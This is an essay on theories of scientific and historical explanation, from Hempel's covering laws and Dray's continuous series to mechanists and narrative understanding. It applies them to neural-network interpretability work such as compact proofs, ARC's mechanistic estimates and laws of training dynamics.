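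### What would a successful rewriting prove?

We can easily turn a description of a mechanism into a deduction. Suppose a car moves because its engine is running, its accelerator is down and its wheels are turning. If we add the premise that a car moves whenever it has parts like these doing things like these, it follows that the car moves, but the new premise doesn't explain how. We could do the same with any description, so mechanists would have no reason to care if Cartwright and colleagues had shown only this.

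They require more than this, because their laws must also hold outside the mechanism. The law of the lever applies to seesaws as well as cisterns, and the law of gravity also applies to apples. But a mechanist can accept that the regularity follows from such laws and deny that this is why the mechanism explains it. Similarly, the explanation of an eclipse implies that the Moon exists, but that isn't what makes it a good explanation.

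We can test whether a law contributes to an explanation by changing the law and keeping the rest of the description. Suppose the Sun's pull weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The length of a planet's year would then be proportional to r², so a year on Mars would be 1.524², or about 2.32, times as long as ours, which is about 848 days instead of 687. "The Sun pulls on the planets, and pulls less on those further away" would still be true. Unlike the law of gravity, then, that description cannot explain why the Martian year has 687 days and not 848.

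The same test gives a more modest result for the cistern. To explain how pressing the handle opens the valve, we only need to know how the parts connect and assume that the lever doesn't bend and the rod doesn't snap. We need the law of the lever to explain why a light press is enough.

A mechanist could answer that a full description of the Sun's activity would include how strongly it pulls at each distance, and so would already contain the inverse-square relation without anyone adding a law. This is reasonable, but a mechanist who says it accepts that the relation helps to explain the regularity. The two sides still disagree about whether masses pull on each other in this way because a law governs them, or whether the law just summarises how they pull. The derivation is the same in either case, so we can't use it to decide which view is right.

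Cartwright and colleagues also argue, without relying on numbers, that when a mechanism's workings amount to some behaviour, there must be a reason why they do. Ten people in a room might make up a quorum of a university committee, but only because a rule specifies who has to be there. In the same way, they think, the movements of ions amount to the transmission of a signal only because of the laws that the ions obey. A mechanist can reply that this changes the question. Someone who asks how a nerve cell transmits a signal wants to know what the parts do, and may not be asking why those activities have that result.

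The reply is fair to some people who ask how things work. It is less convincing as a general defence, because mechanists claim to explain *why* as well as how. Bechtel and Abrahamsen say that biologists explain why something happens by explaining how it happens.

Cartwright and colleagues accept that laws may not always be available, because some parts may behave differently inside a mechanism than elsewhere and some causes may fall under no law at all. In such cases, they say, it may be reasonable to call a description of what happens an explanation. If so, some mechanistic explanations explain without deriving a regularity from laws, though such a derivation often explains things that the description alone does not, such as how long a process takes or how large its effect is.

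## When does a sequence of stages explain rather than merely recount?

A yearbook may list the year's main events in order, but the list does not explain the last of them. Hempel makes this point about *genetic explanation* (from "genesis", not "gene"), in which a historian presents an event as the outcome of a series of earlier stages. He holds that the series explains its last stage only if general principles link each stage to the next and make the next at least fairly probable.

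Hempel's main example is the sale of indulgences, in which the medieval Church reduced people's punishment for their sins in return for money. In the ninth century a pope promised absolution to soldiers who died fighting the Church's enemies. Later popes extended the offer to everyone who went on a crusade, then to people who gave money instead of going, and eventually to people who helped pay for churches and other projects at home. Hempel thinks this sequence explains the sale of indulgences only because we accept some general assumptions about what motivates people, such as that they will pay to escape a punishment they fear, and that rulers who need money tend to extend a practice that raises it.

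New facts also enter at later stages. For example, the cost of a new church in the fifteenth century did not follow from a promise to soldiers in the ninth. Hempel allows for this by treating each stage as partly the result of the previous stage and partly a set of further facts that the historian simply adds. A genetic explanation is therefore a series of short arguments, each with some new premises, rather than one long deduction from the first stage.

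Each stage in a sequence can be likely given the one before, even though the final outcome was unlikely at the start. This weakens the idea that an explanation shows its outcome was to be expected. For example, if five further stages follow the first, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the one before, the chance of getting from the first stage to the last is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%.

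### The seized engine

William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), describes a car engine that has seized up. The mechanic says that the oil reservoir leaked, but the owner knows nothing about engines and doesn't see why that would stop the car. The mechanic then explains step by step that the oil ran out through the leak, so none reached the cylinder, which left the cylinder walls dry and made the piston stick. Dray calls this the model of the *continuous series*. It resembles the mechanists' productive continuity, though Dray was writing about history.

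If the mechanic had instead offered a law that engines like this one always seize when the reservoir leaks, the owner could have deduced that the engine would seize, but still would not have understood why.

A defender of laws can reply that each of the mechanic's steps relies on a generalisation, such as that oil runs out of a hole in the bottom of a container or that dry metal surfaces stick when they rub together. Hempel makes this argument about Dewey's soap bubbles. He thinks that anyone who claims that one stage yielded the next presupposes laws. The reply is right about the engine, because the story about the leak would explain nothing if the owner believed that dry pistons slide as easily as oiled ones.

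But the reply does not explain what the owner gained. The single law about leaks already allowed a deduction, so the improvement cannot come just from having a law. Wider laws may help, since friction affects much more than engines, but narrow ones would help too. "When the reservoir empties, the pipe runs dry" and "when the pipe runs dry, the piston sticks" apply only to engines of this design, yet they show how the leak led to the seizure. The intermediate steps themselves therefore add to the explanation, even if each needs a generalisation.

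Historians find it harder to state the generalisations. *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, an earlier chapter of Dray's book, discusses the claim that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. The obvious law is that rulers who ignore their subjects' interests become unpopular, but a historian could think of a few exceptions, reject the law, and still keep the explanation. Dray thinks this leaves defenders of laws with a dilemma. They could say only that such rulers *usually* become unpopular, but he doubts that this explains Louis's unpopularity, since it would fit a king who stayed popular just as well. Or they could keep the strict law and say that the explanation merely suggests it, but then the explanation doesn't depend on the law.

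Looking for a more general law doesn't help either. Hempel had proposed that farmers left the Dust Bowl, the drought-stricken plains of the United States, because populations tend to move to places with better living conditions. Dray points out that the more general such a law is, the harder it is to think of anything it rules out.

The dilemma is less damaging than it looks. On Hempel's statistical model, a law that such rulers usually become unpopular gives us reason to expect that Louis would, and none to expect that he would stay popular, so it does not explain both outcomes equally well. A defender of covering laws can also borrow Dray's idea and divide the story into smaller steps. Louis's wars were expensive, they led to heavy taxes, and people resent heavy taxes that bring them no benefit. Each of these is easier to accept than a law about rulers in general. *Who's Afraid of the Big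 Bad Wolf?*, a 2021 essay on Dray's theory of historical explanation, argues that an excessive fear of letting covering laws back in hindered his more fruitful ideas. The continuous series seems to be one of these, since it would still be useful even if every step relied on a generalisation.

### Mechanisms that happen once

The literary critic Roland Barthes died in 1980 after a laundry truck hit him on his way home from lunch with the politician François Mitterrand. There is no regular connection between such lunches and such deaths. Even so, Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, argues that a mechanism killed Barthes, and that historical narratives in general describe mechanisms of this kind. He calls a collection of interacting parts an *ephemeral mechanism* if it meets these conditions:

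1. Direct, invariant, change-relating generalisations describe how the parts interact.
2. The parts may have come together by chance or through outside factors.
3. Their arrangement is short-lived and unstable, and is not one of many instances of a type.

The first condition comes from Glennan's 2002 definition of a mechanism and allows him to say what was relevant to the death. The truck's momentum and solidity mattered, because we know how heavy, fast-moving objects injure people, but the name of the laundry painted on its side did not. Salmon's theory, which explains an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it, has trouble making this distinction. Glennan illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A billiards player chalks the cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. The cue gives the cue ball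 both momentum and a blue mark, and we cannot tell which of the two sank the eight ball merely by tracing the balls' paths.

Glennan admits that this resembles Hempel's demand for a law at every link, but says that his generalisations, unlike Hempel's laws, have exceptions and depend on further mechanisms. For instance, regiments typically march when a general orders them to, but not if the message gets garbled or the soldiers mutiny. Since Hempel also accepted statistical laws, their views are closer than Glennan suggests. Someone who agrees with Bogen that causes need no regularities would drop the first condition.

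Glennan also holds that a narrative explains an outcome only to the extent that it shows the outcome was necessary. He imagines a graduate student who takes his own life after his mother dies, his girlfriend leaves him and he fails his exams. Most people who suffer such losses do not do this, so Glennan concludes that the story does not really explain the death. This seems too strict, because the losses could help to explain why the student died that year and not the year before, even if they may not explain why he died when others in his position did not. The case resembles Scriven's example of paresis, where the cause rarely produces the effect but helps to explain it when it does.

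### Order, contingency and endings

A story puts events in order, includes some that could easily have gone differently, and leads to an ending that somebody has chosen. Events in a repeatable mechanism also happen in order. A neuroscientist's account of how neurons fire is, in Glennan's words, a "generalized narrative", because it tells how one event gives rise to the next without being about any particular neuron. A historian has only one run of events to study, but neurons go through the same stages repeatedly, so researchers can observe one stage in one cell and another stage in a different cell.

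One-off and repeatable mechanisms both depend on chance, but at different points. Barthes would have lived if he had crossed the street a little later, so an explanation of his death has to include the chance arrangement of the parts. The accidents behind a repeatable mechanism are in its history, which we can usually leave out. For example, we can explain how cells divide to make sperm and eggs without knowing how that process evolved.

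The choice of ending matters more in history than in the study of repeatable mechanisms. Glennan (2014), in *Aspects of Human Historiographic Explanation*, discusses the battle of Antietam in the American Civil War. The battle was a stalemate if we want to explain where the armies stood that evening, but it was the victory Lincoln had been waiting for if we want to explain why he announced that he would free the slaves in the rebel states. Nobody could have given the second explanation on the day of the battle. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) lists being known only in retrospect among the features of historical narratives. Scientists also choose where to end the description of a repeatable mechanism, but they can choose the ending before the next run begins.

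Many events fit both patterns. We can explain the 2008 stock market crash as the result of particular decisions, such as the US government's refusal to rescue the bank Lehman Brothers, or as another speculative bubble bursting. Glennan thinks the right kind of explanation often depends on how finely we describe what we want to explain. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand helps to explain why the First World War began exactly when it did, while the system of alliances may explain why there was a war between the great powers at all.

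Sometimes, though, the disagreement is about the facts. Some historians think that American industry made an Allied victory in the Second World War almost certain, whatever happened in particular battles. Others think the victory depended on luck, such as the American aircraft carriers being away when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. They disagree about what would have happened if the carriers had been in port, and describing the war differently can't settle that.

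### Understanding as following a story

Siegel argues in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* that understanding something scientifically means being in the same kind of mental state as when we follow a story. In *Treasure Island*, we see each major event as helping or hindering the hunt for Flint's treasure. Similarly, we understand a phenomenon when we grasp how its causes *bear on* it. In Siegel's full definition, a model promotes a person's understanding of a phenomenon if and only if the model explains the phenomenon and the person represents how the causes bear on it.

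The argument starts from an example by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation for someone, who gets a job because of it, meets a partner there, and eventually has grandchildren. Siegel compares several accounts of this:

- **The bare claim:** Lewis's letter caused the grandchildren to exist.
- **The story:** The letter got the person a job at Cornell, where they met their partner. They had children, who had children.
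- **The extra facts:** The letter caused the grandchildren to exist. Lewis wrote it because the person's dissertation impressed him, he sent it by post, and someone on the hiring committee admired his work.

Siegel claims that the story and the extra facts let us answer the same number of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, there would have been no grandchildren if a thief had stolen the letter from the mail truck. But only the story lets us see how a letter could lead to grandchildren. Siegel concludes that all these accounts explain, but only the story gives us understanding.

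The difference may have less to do with our minds than Siegel thinks. The extra facts mostly concern what led up to the job and leave out everything between the job and the grandchildren, so a mechanist could say that this account has a gap. Siegel anticipates this reply and offers another version, which mentions the same events as the story but describes them differently: the person got a teaching job and met Y in 1991, then A and B were born, and then the grandchildren were born. This is harder to follow, but it also has gaps, because it leaves out that the job led to the meeting with Y and that A and B were their children.

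Siegel's account is more convincing about why mechanisms help people understand. We can use the ideal gas law to calculate how much the pressure rises when we heat a gas in a sealed container, without knowing how heating raises it. A description of the molecules moving faster and striking the walls harder and more often explains how. Siegel does not claim that a mechanism always produces understanding, or that understanding always needs one. People also differ in what they already know, so the bare claim about the letter might be enough for a friend of the family.

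One could object that "bearing on" is too vague to study, especially as Siegel treats it as a basic kind of mental representation that we cannot define further. Siegel answers with experiments in which patients looked at a picture book about a boy who loses his pet frog and later finds it. Psychologists checked whether the patients recognised the frog at the end as the one that had gone missing. Patients with certain kinds of dementia often failed to, while people with amnesia for events in their own lives still could. This shows that psychologists can measure an ability that following a story requires, but not that understanding a gas or a neuron consists in using the same ability.

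### Could a false story do the same?

A false story can give us the same feeling. Suppose the owner's engine seized because of a blocked pipe, and the reservoir never leaked. The mechanic's story about the leak would be just as easy to follow and would leave the owner feeling just as enlightened. Watson's mistaken theory that amino acids fall into matching holes in RNA had the same appeal. A language model's account of its own reasoning can be equally easy to follow whether or not it matches what the network computed.

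Siegel accepts that a person can represent one thing as bearing on another when the first has no effect on the second, and calls the result a mere *sense* of understanding. Real understanding also requires the causal claims to be true. This distinction is sensible, but someone who has the feeling cannot use it to check whether they understand. To find out whether the leak caused the seizure, the owner has to look for oil under the car, however clear the story seemed.

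In sciences such as natural history, the surviving evidence usually fits several sequences of events. Swaim suggests in *The Roles of Possibility and Mechanism in Narrative Explanation* that a causal mechanism can give us a reason to prefer one of them. It does if we have independent evidence that the mechanism exists and operated in the case we are explaining. If we have only imagined how it might work, it adds detail to the story without making it more likely to be true.

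### Which causes, which parts and how much detail?

Even a true story without gaps can be a bad explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists have not said what distinguishes good descriptions of mechanisms from bad ones. She thinks they have hardly got beyond the slogan that "some explanations show how things work". Her test case is again a neuron that releases neurotransmitter when neurotransmitter reaches it. She gives the textbook account and then three bad ones, none of which has to contain a false statement.

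A sequence of stages can fail to explain because it includes something that isn't a cause. Suppose that whenever neurotransmitter binds to the cell, the membrane nearby vibrates slightly, with no effect on the later stages. There is still a regular sequence in which neurotransmitter arrives, the membrane vibrates, calcium enters the far end of the cell, and the cell releases neurotransmitter. This is also a problem for Hempel's account of genetic explanation, which would count the sequence as an explanation because a reliable generalisation links each stage to the next.

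Mechanists who rely on activities would say that the vibration does not produce calcium's entry. But Bogen and Machamer deny that there is any informative general account of what makes an activity productive, and leave it to scientists to identify the productive ones. Franklin-Hall objects that this gives us no standard for rejecting the vibration story. Woodward's intervention test gives a better answer. If we could hold the membrane still without changing anything else, the calcium would enter anyway, so the vibration is not a cause. Franklin-Hall finds this answer reasonable, but says that mechanists who give it have borrowed their account of causation from elsewhere. This is a fair complaint about how much the mechanists have contributed, but it does not show that their explanations lack a standard for causes.

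Franklin-Hall's second bad account divides the neuron into four parts of equal length. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases neurotransmitter. These causal claims are true, but nobody would put them in a textbook. Craver requires a real component to have a stable cluster of properties, to exist under normal conditions, and to be something scientists can detect in several independent ways and use to change other things. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons pass these tests unless the demand for stability is very strict. But demanding the greatest possible stability would also rule out proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and leave only the basic particles of physics.

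Craver also has a test called *mutual manipulability*. A part is a component of a mechanism if changing the part can change what the whole does, and activating the whole can change what the part does. Quarter-neurons pass this test too. Damaging one quarter can stop the neuron from releasing neurotransmitter, and stimulating the neuron changes the state of every quarter.

The best reply for mechanists may be to compare what we can learn from the two divisions about possible changes. An account that mentions sodium channels lets us work out what happens if a drug blocks them, or if there is less sodium outside the cell. An account in quarters does not, though it would help answer the different question of how far along the cell a signal got before it died out.

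This reply has trouble with the remaining bad account, which describes every atom in the neuron. If answering more questions makes an explanation better, this account should be better than the one that describes channels. Franklin-Hall argues more generally that whatever mechanists gain by describing one level down, they should gain more by describing the lowest level. Many mechanists say that we should explain a mechanism by its immediate components, and that the components of those components explain something else. But to apply this rule, we first have to know what counts as a component, which is the question the quarter-neurons raised.

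Mechanists can answer that an explanation should leave out details that make no difference to what it explains. In one of Glennan's examples, an informer betrays a spy, and it doesn't matter whether the message was spoken or written. Similarly, if two sodium ions swapped places, the neuron would still fire. Franklin-Hall thinks this appeal to difference-making is the mechanists' most promising answer to where to stop, although she criticises it in another paper.

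An explanation of how a neuron fires need not list every atom, but leaving out detail can't be the only aim. If it were, we could say that the neuron responds to neurotransmitter and stop there. How much detail to include depends on which changes we are asking about. Somebody designing a drug to block sodium channels needs to know the shape of the pore, while somebody working out which neurons excite which others can usually ignore the channels.

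## Can a neural network's behaviour be deduced, and does the deduction explain it?

Researchers can deduce an artificial neural network's output for any input because its weights and layout describe it completely, whereas nobody can list every atom in a biological neuron.

A network that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, is small enough to work through by hand. It uses an operation called *ReLU* (for "rectified linear unit"), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged:

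h = ReLU(a − b)

output = b + h

The weights on a, b and h are all 1 or −1. If a is 41 and b is 17, then h is 24 and the output is 41. Anyone who accepts the weights, the formulas and the input must also accept the output, so the forward pass is a valid deduction.

The same goes for a large language model, though its forward pass involves billions of weights. If the software then picks the next word at random, only the probability of that pick can be deduced, as with the decay of Railton's uranium nucleus.

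### Where is the law?

The premises of this deduction are true, we can test them, and they imply the output. But the deduction seems to lack the law that Hempel requires. The weights are particular facts, because training could have produced different ones, and the layout of the network is also a particular fact. Everything else is arithmetic, such as "41 − 17 = 24", which could not have been false. The derivation of the length of the year used algebra to connect its steps, but it also relied on the law of gravity, a claim about the world that could have been false.

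The law that Hempel requires could come from the physics of the computer. If the explanandum is that a screen displays 41, the explanans can include the physical laws that govern the chips. But the physics matters here only because it makes the chips do the arithmetic correctly, and any other machine that did the same arithmetic would display the same number.

Another candidate is the generalisation that this network always returns the larger number. Unlike the baldness of the school board, it is not a coincidence, and we can use it to predict what the network would do with a pair nobody has tried. But it describes a single object, and it is what we want to explain.

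There may also be laws about the kinds of network that training produces. A forward pass does not use them, because it starts from weights that training has already fixed.

If we ignore the chips, a forward pass meets all of Hempel's conditions except the one about laws. His followers could relax that condition and accept mathematics in place of laws. This would be reasonable, since Hempel and Oppenheim introduced the condition to exclude trivial arguments, and a forward pass is not trivial. But the deduction would still leave much unexplained.

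### What complete knowledge leaves out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the problem using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and how its hardware carries out that procedure. Researchers know a neural network's hardware level, including all the multiplications, but often don't know what procedure the multiplications carry out.

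This happens even in tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, has published a collection of them called *AlgZoo*. Some of these networks read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. ARC's researchers think they fully understand the one with 10 weights, which handles two numbers, and more or less understand the one with 32, which handles three. Despite substantial effort, they still do not fully understand one with 432 weights, which handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

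The researchers did find out what some of the network's parts do. One of its 16 neurons (units that each hold a single activation) holds the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Its formula relies on the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, which is the two-number network rearranged. The researchers worked out five neurons, but most of the other eleven have denser connections. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, which shows that the idea works but not that the trained network uses it throughout.

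A forward pass also explains only why the network produced a particular output, such as 41, on one occasion. Researchers usually want to explain a regularity, such as why the network always returns the larger number.

### Two proofs of the same fact

Suppose a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, so a computer can prove that the two-number network always returns the larger number by running it on every pair and checking the output.

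We can also argue by cases:

- If a is at least b, then a − b is not negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the output is b + (a − b) = a.
- If a is less than b, then a − b is negative, so ReLU turns it into zero, and the output is b.

The two proofs have the same conclusion and neither uses an empirical law, but only the argument by cases seems to explain why the network works.

Length cannot be the whole reason the argument by cases explains better than checking every pair. If a and b could only be 0 or 1, checking all four pairs would be about as short as the argument, but the argument would still be the better explanation.

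A better reason is that the argument by cases shows what matters to the result. Only the sign of a − b decides which case applies, so the same reasoning covers fractions, negative numbers and numbers above 63. The argument also helps us work out what would happen if the network were different. Suppose we change the weight on b inside the ReLU from −1 to −0.9. If a is less than nine-tenths of b, the ReLU still gives zero and the answer is still right. If a is at least b, the output is b + a − 0.9b, which is too high by a tenth of b. For 41 and 17, the network now returns 42.7 instead of 41. Someone who has only the list of 4,096 results would have to run the network on every pair again to find this out.

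The exhaustive check has a similar defect to the derivation of Kepler's laws from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law. It establishes a regularity by checking every case the regularity covers, and Hempel's conditions do not exclude it either.

Checking cases can explain something, since the better argument also involves checking two. Those two cases are informative because, in each, the same reason applies to many inputs.

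### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this contrast in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small networks, each from different random starting weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and its *tightness* by how close the proven figure comes to the true accuracy.

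The networks are one-layer transformers, a simple version of the design behind language models. A transformer uses *attention* to decide how much each item in a sequence should influence the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and nearly 500 times as much as a number smaller by five. The network then copies whichever number gets the most attention, so it usually outputs the largest. The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

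With no knowledge of this method, one can still run the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by using what they knew:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the network | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
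| Sub-cubic | Also the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding parts | The same facts, but less about which parts vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof avoids checking most sequences by showing that the network is right about a mixed sequence if it is right about certain simpler ones. For example, to cover 10, 30, 50, 20, it is enough to check sequences with the same maximum, 50, and the same last number, 20, whose other places all hold one number, such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. The sub-cubic proofs also treat all numbers well below the maximum together, assuming the worst case for them.

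The last two rows of the table differ because of how the proofs add up contributions from different parts of the network. Suppose two parts depend on the same input number. When it is 1, they contribute 10 and 0, and when it is 2, they contribute 0 and 10. The total is always 10. But if we find the smallest value of each part separately, we get 0 and 0, and can prove only that the total is at least 0. Knowing how the parts vary together lets us prove a higher minimum without a longer proof.

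The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower, which is a good trade-off. The sub-cubic proof is much less impressive, since it leaves about 30 points of the network's accuracy unproven. Some other short proofs guarantee an accuracy of almost zero.

Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same kind across networks. Some proofs simplify the attention pattern by assuming that it depends only on the size of the number receiving attention. In networks where this assumption was closer to the truth, the proven accuracy tended to be higher, without the proof being any longer. How well an explanation matches the network therefore affects the proven accuracy separately from how simple the explanation is.

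This can help researchers choose between explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two research teams that gave contradictory explanations of how a network performs the same algebraic task. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper on compact proofs, Wu and colleagues found that a more detailed explanation of this kind of task gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

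The length of a proof is a poor measure of how well it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. Gross and colleagues used ordinary methods to work out how their networks find the maximum before they wrote the proofs, and they say that the proofs led to no "qualitatively novel insights". Compact proofs are good for testing an existing explanation, but so far they have been less useful for finding new ones.

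### Why proofs fail for larger networks

The main obstacle is error with no known structure. An explanation usually simplifies the network, and each simplification introduces a small error. If nobody knows how the errors combine, a proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose there are 100 errors, each of size 1 and as likely to be positive as negative. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 10 in size. But a proof that cannot rule out the worst case, where all the errors have the same sign, has to allow for a total of 100.

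Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to build a proof from a *crosscoder*, a tool that researchers train to redescribe a network's activations at many layers in terms of one set of features. This would save them from writing a proof by hand for each network. At each layer, the proof multiplies the previous error by the most that the layer could amplify it, then adds a new error:

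new total = K × old total + new error

In an invented example where K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the total is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After ten layers it is over 100, even if the true error stays tiny throughout. In the networks the paper studies, which write simple children's stories, this method gives a useful guarantee for a single layer but none for the whole network.

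Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that researchers can train the crosscoder to reduce this overlap. In an ordinary crosscoder, the most important feature accounted on average for about 30% of what reached a neuron. Adding a penalty for overlap raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. The explanation becomes easier to use in a proof because researchers choose a simpler description of the same network.

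Other researchers use *verifiers*, programs that prove what a network will do across a whole range of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find circuits with provable guarantees, but current verifiers cannot handle the most advanced networks.

A further problem is that explanations of large language models often describe a stand-in, a second network trained to imitate a layer of the original using features that are easier to interpret. We could deduce everything about the stand-in and still be wrong about the language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to calculate an upper bound on how far such stand-ins can depart from a layer when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. For the small language model GPT-2, the possible gap was larger in later layers. They also found actual inputs that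 produced larger gaps in those layers, so the verifier's caution was not the only reason for the increase.

Retraining one stand-in to be easier to verify reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only that two or three of its 20 most active features would stay among the most active under such changes. They think this is partly due to the language model, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. They also had to treat each layer separately, because verifiers cannot yet follow a range of inputs through the whole model.

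### Explaining without proving

ARC's researchers no longer try to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, but they still reason from the network's structure to try to find a *mechanistic estimate* of its accuracy. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts this with running the network on a random sample of inputs. A sample can show that a network is usually right, and hence that there is some reason for this, without showing what the reason is.

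The formula b + ReLU(a − b) is a simple case. Suppose a and b are independent random numbers that follow the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can calculate the average output without choosing any values of a and b. The average of b is 0. The difference a − b also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √2, so the average of ReLU(a − b) is √2/√(2π) = 1/√π. The average output is therefore 1/√π, or about 0.56. Estimating it to within about 0.01 by sampling would take roughly 7,000 pairs.

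This answer is exact, but for larger networks ARC usually has to assume that things are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. Suppose a program raises an alarm only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the alarm goes off for one input in 10¹⁸, which is too rare to estimate by sampling. If we then learn that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to one in 10¹².

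Mechanistic estimates therefore resemble Hempel's statistical explanations, which further information can also overturn. Assuming independence also avoids the problem that made the proofs fail, because an estimate can then treat 100 errors as mostly cancelling out. But the estimate may be badly wrong if the errors are related in a way nobody has noticed.

ARC faced a version of Hempel's problem about restating a regularity. Its researchers wanted to say that every network has a short explanation from which a program can estimate the average output at least as well as by sampling. But the "explanation" could simply state the average. They therefore required the explanation to help answer a range of randomly selected questions about the network, while being roughly no larger than the network. This requirement is sensible and fits the max example, where we also learned about other inputs and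 other weights from the argument by cases.

ARC does not require the explanation to be understandable to humans. It might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as a program can use it. Hempel's conditions do not require that anybody can follow the argument either. But this would not satisfy the owner of the seized engine in Dray's example, who wanted to see how the leak stopped the car. Such an explanation could be very useful for detecting rare failures and still leave people as puzzled as before.

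ARC also uses a method called *surprise accounting* to decide when an explanation is complete. One bit is the surprise you would feel if somebody correctly predicted a coin toss. For the network with 10 weights, ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in some regions of the input, and 22 for finding that other coefficients are almost exactly equal, for a total of 40 bits. An explanation is complete if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training needed to find such a network. ARC thinks that 40 bits probably meets this standard.

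The explanation goes through the regions one by one, so ARC is willing to count a fairly brute-force argument as full understanding of a very small network, but not of a deep one, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Accepting a brute-force argument seems right when there is no further pattern to find. ARC gives the example of a program whose output depends on only ten binary digits and is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations. If that figure is due to chance, there is no better way to explain it than to check every combination. The two-number network is different because it had a pattern that the exhaustive check did not reveal.

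The approach has had some success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights. The method passes an approximate description of the whole range of inputs through the layers, as in the calculation of 0.56, without running the network on any particular input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this was significantly more accurate than sampling for wide networks. Trained networks are harder because training creates relations between parts that an assumption of independence ignores. ARC says it would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of sampling on the network with 432 weights.

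### Could there be laws of neural networks?

None of these deductions and estimates explains why the network has its particular weights, which come from another computation, training. Somebody who knew the initial weights, the data, the order in which training used the data and the rule for adjusting the weights could deduce the final weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about this process is hidden and that the difficulty lies in its complexity. They argue that a general theory of training, which they call *learning mechanics*, is emerging, and they compare some of its findings to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists discovered before they could explain them.

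Some of these findings follow mathematically from how the network and its training work. For example, a network might multiply its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, so that only the product w₁w₂ affects the output. Training changes each weight in proportion to how much the change reduces the *loss*, a number that measures the network's errors. If training takes infinitely small steps, and g is the rate at which the loss changes with the product, then w₁ changes at the rate −gw₂ and w₂ at the rate −gw₁. Both w₁² and w₂² therefore change at the rate −2gw₁w₂, so the difference between them stays the same.

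This *conservation law* can explain why training ends at one pair of weights rather than another. Suppose the weights start at 3 and 1, and the task requires a product of 6. Many pairs have that product, such as 6 and 1 or 3 and 2. But the difference between the squares was 8 at the start and must still be 8 at the end, so training arrives at about 3.35 and 1.79. The law holds whatever the data are, but it depends on the architecture, and real training takes finite steps that break it slightly. Simon and colleagues describe similar laws for larger networks.

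A philosopher who follows Beatty would say this is mathematics, not a law about networks. The empirical claim is that real training comes close to idealised training.

Researchers found other regularities through experiments and have explained them only in part. The *sharpness* of the loss is roughly how much it curves in its most curved direction. When researchers train a typical network using all the data at every step, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2 divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and then stay near that value. Simon and colleagues call this regime the *edge of stability*.

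We can derive the number 2 from a simple case. Let the loss be ½sx², where x is a single weight and s is the sharpness. The slope is sx, so a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηs)x. If η is 0.1 and s is 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and x shrinks towards the minimum at 0. If s is 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and x swings further from the minimum. The boundary is at s = 20, which is 2/η. In real networks the loss has a more complicated shape, which pushes the weights back towards flatter regions when they start to swing. Researchers therefore have a good explanation of why the sharpness stops rising where it does, but they have not yet fully explained why it rises in the first place.

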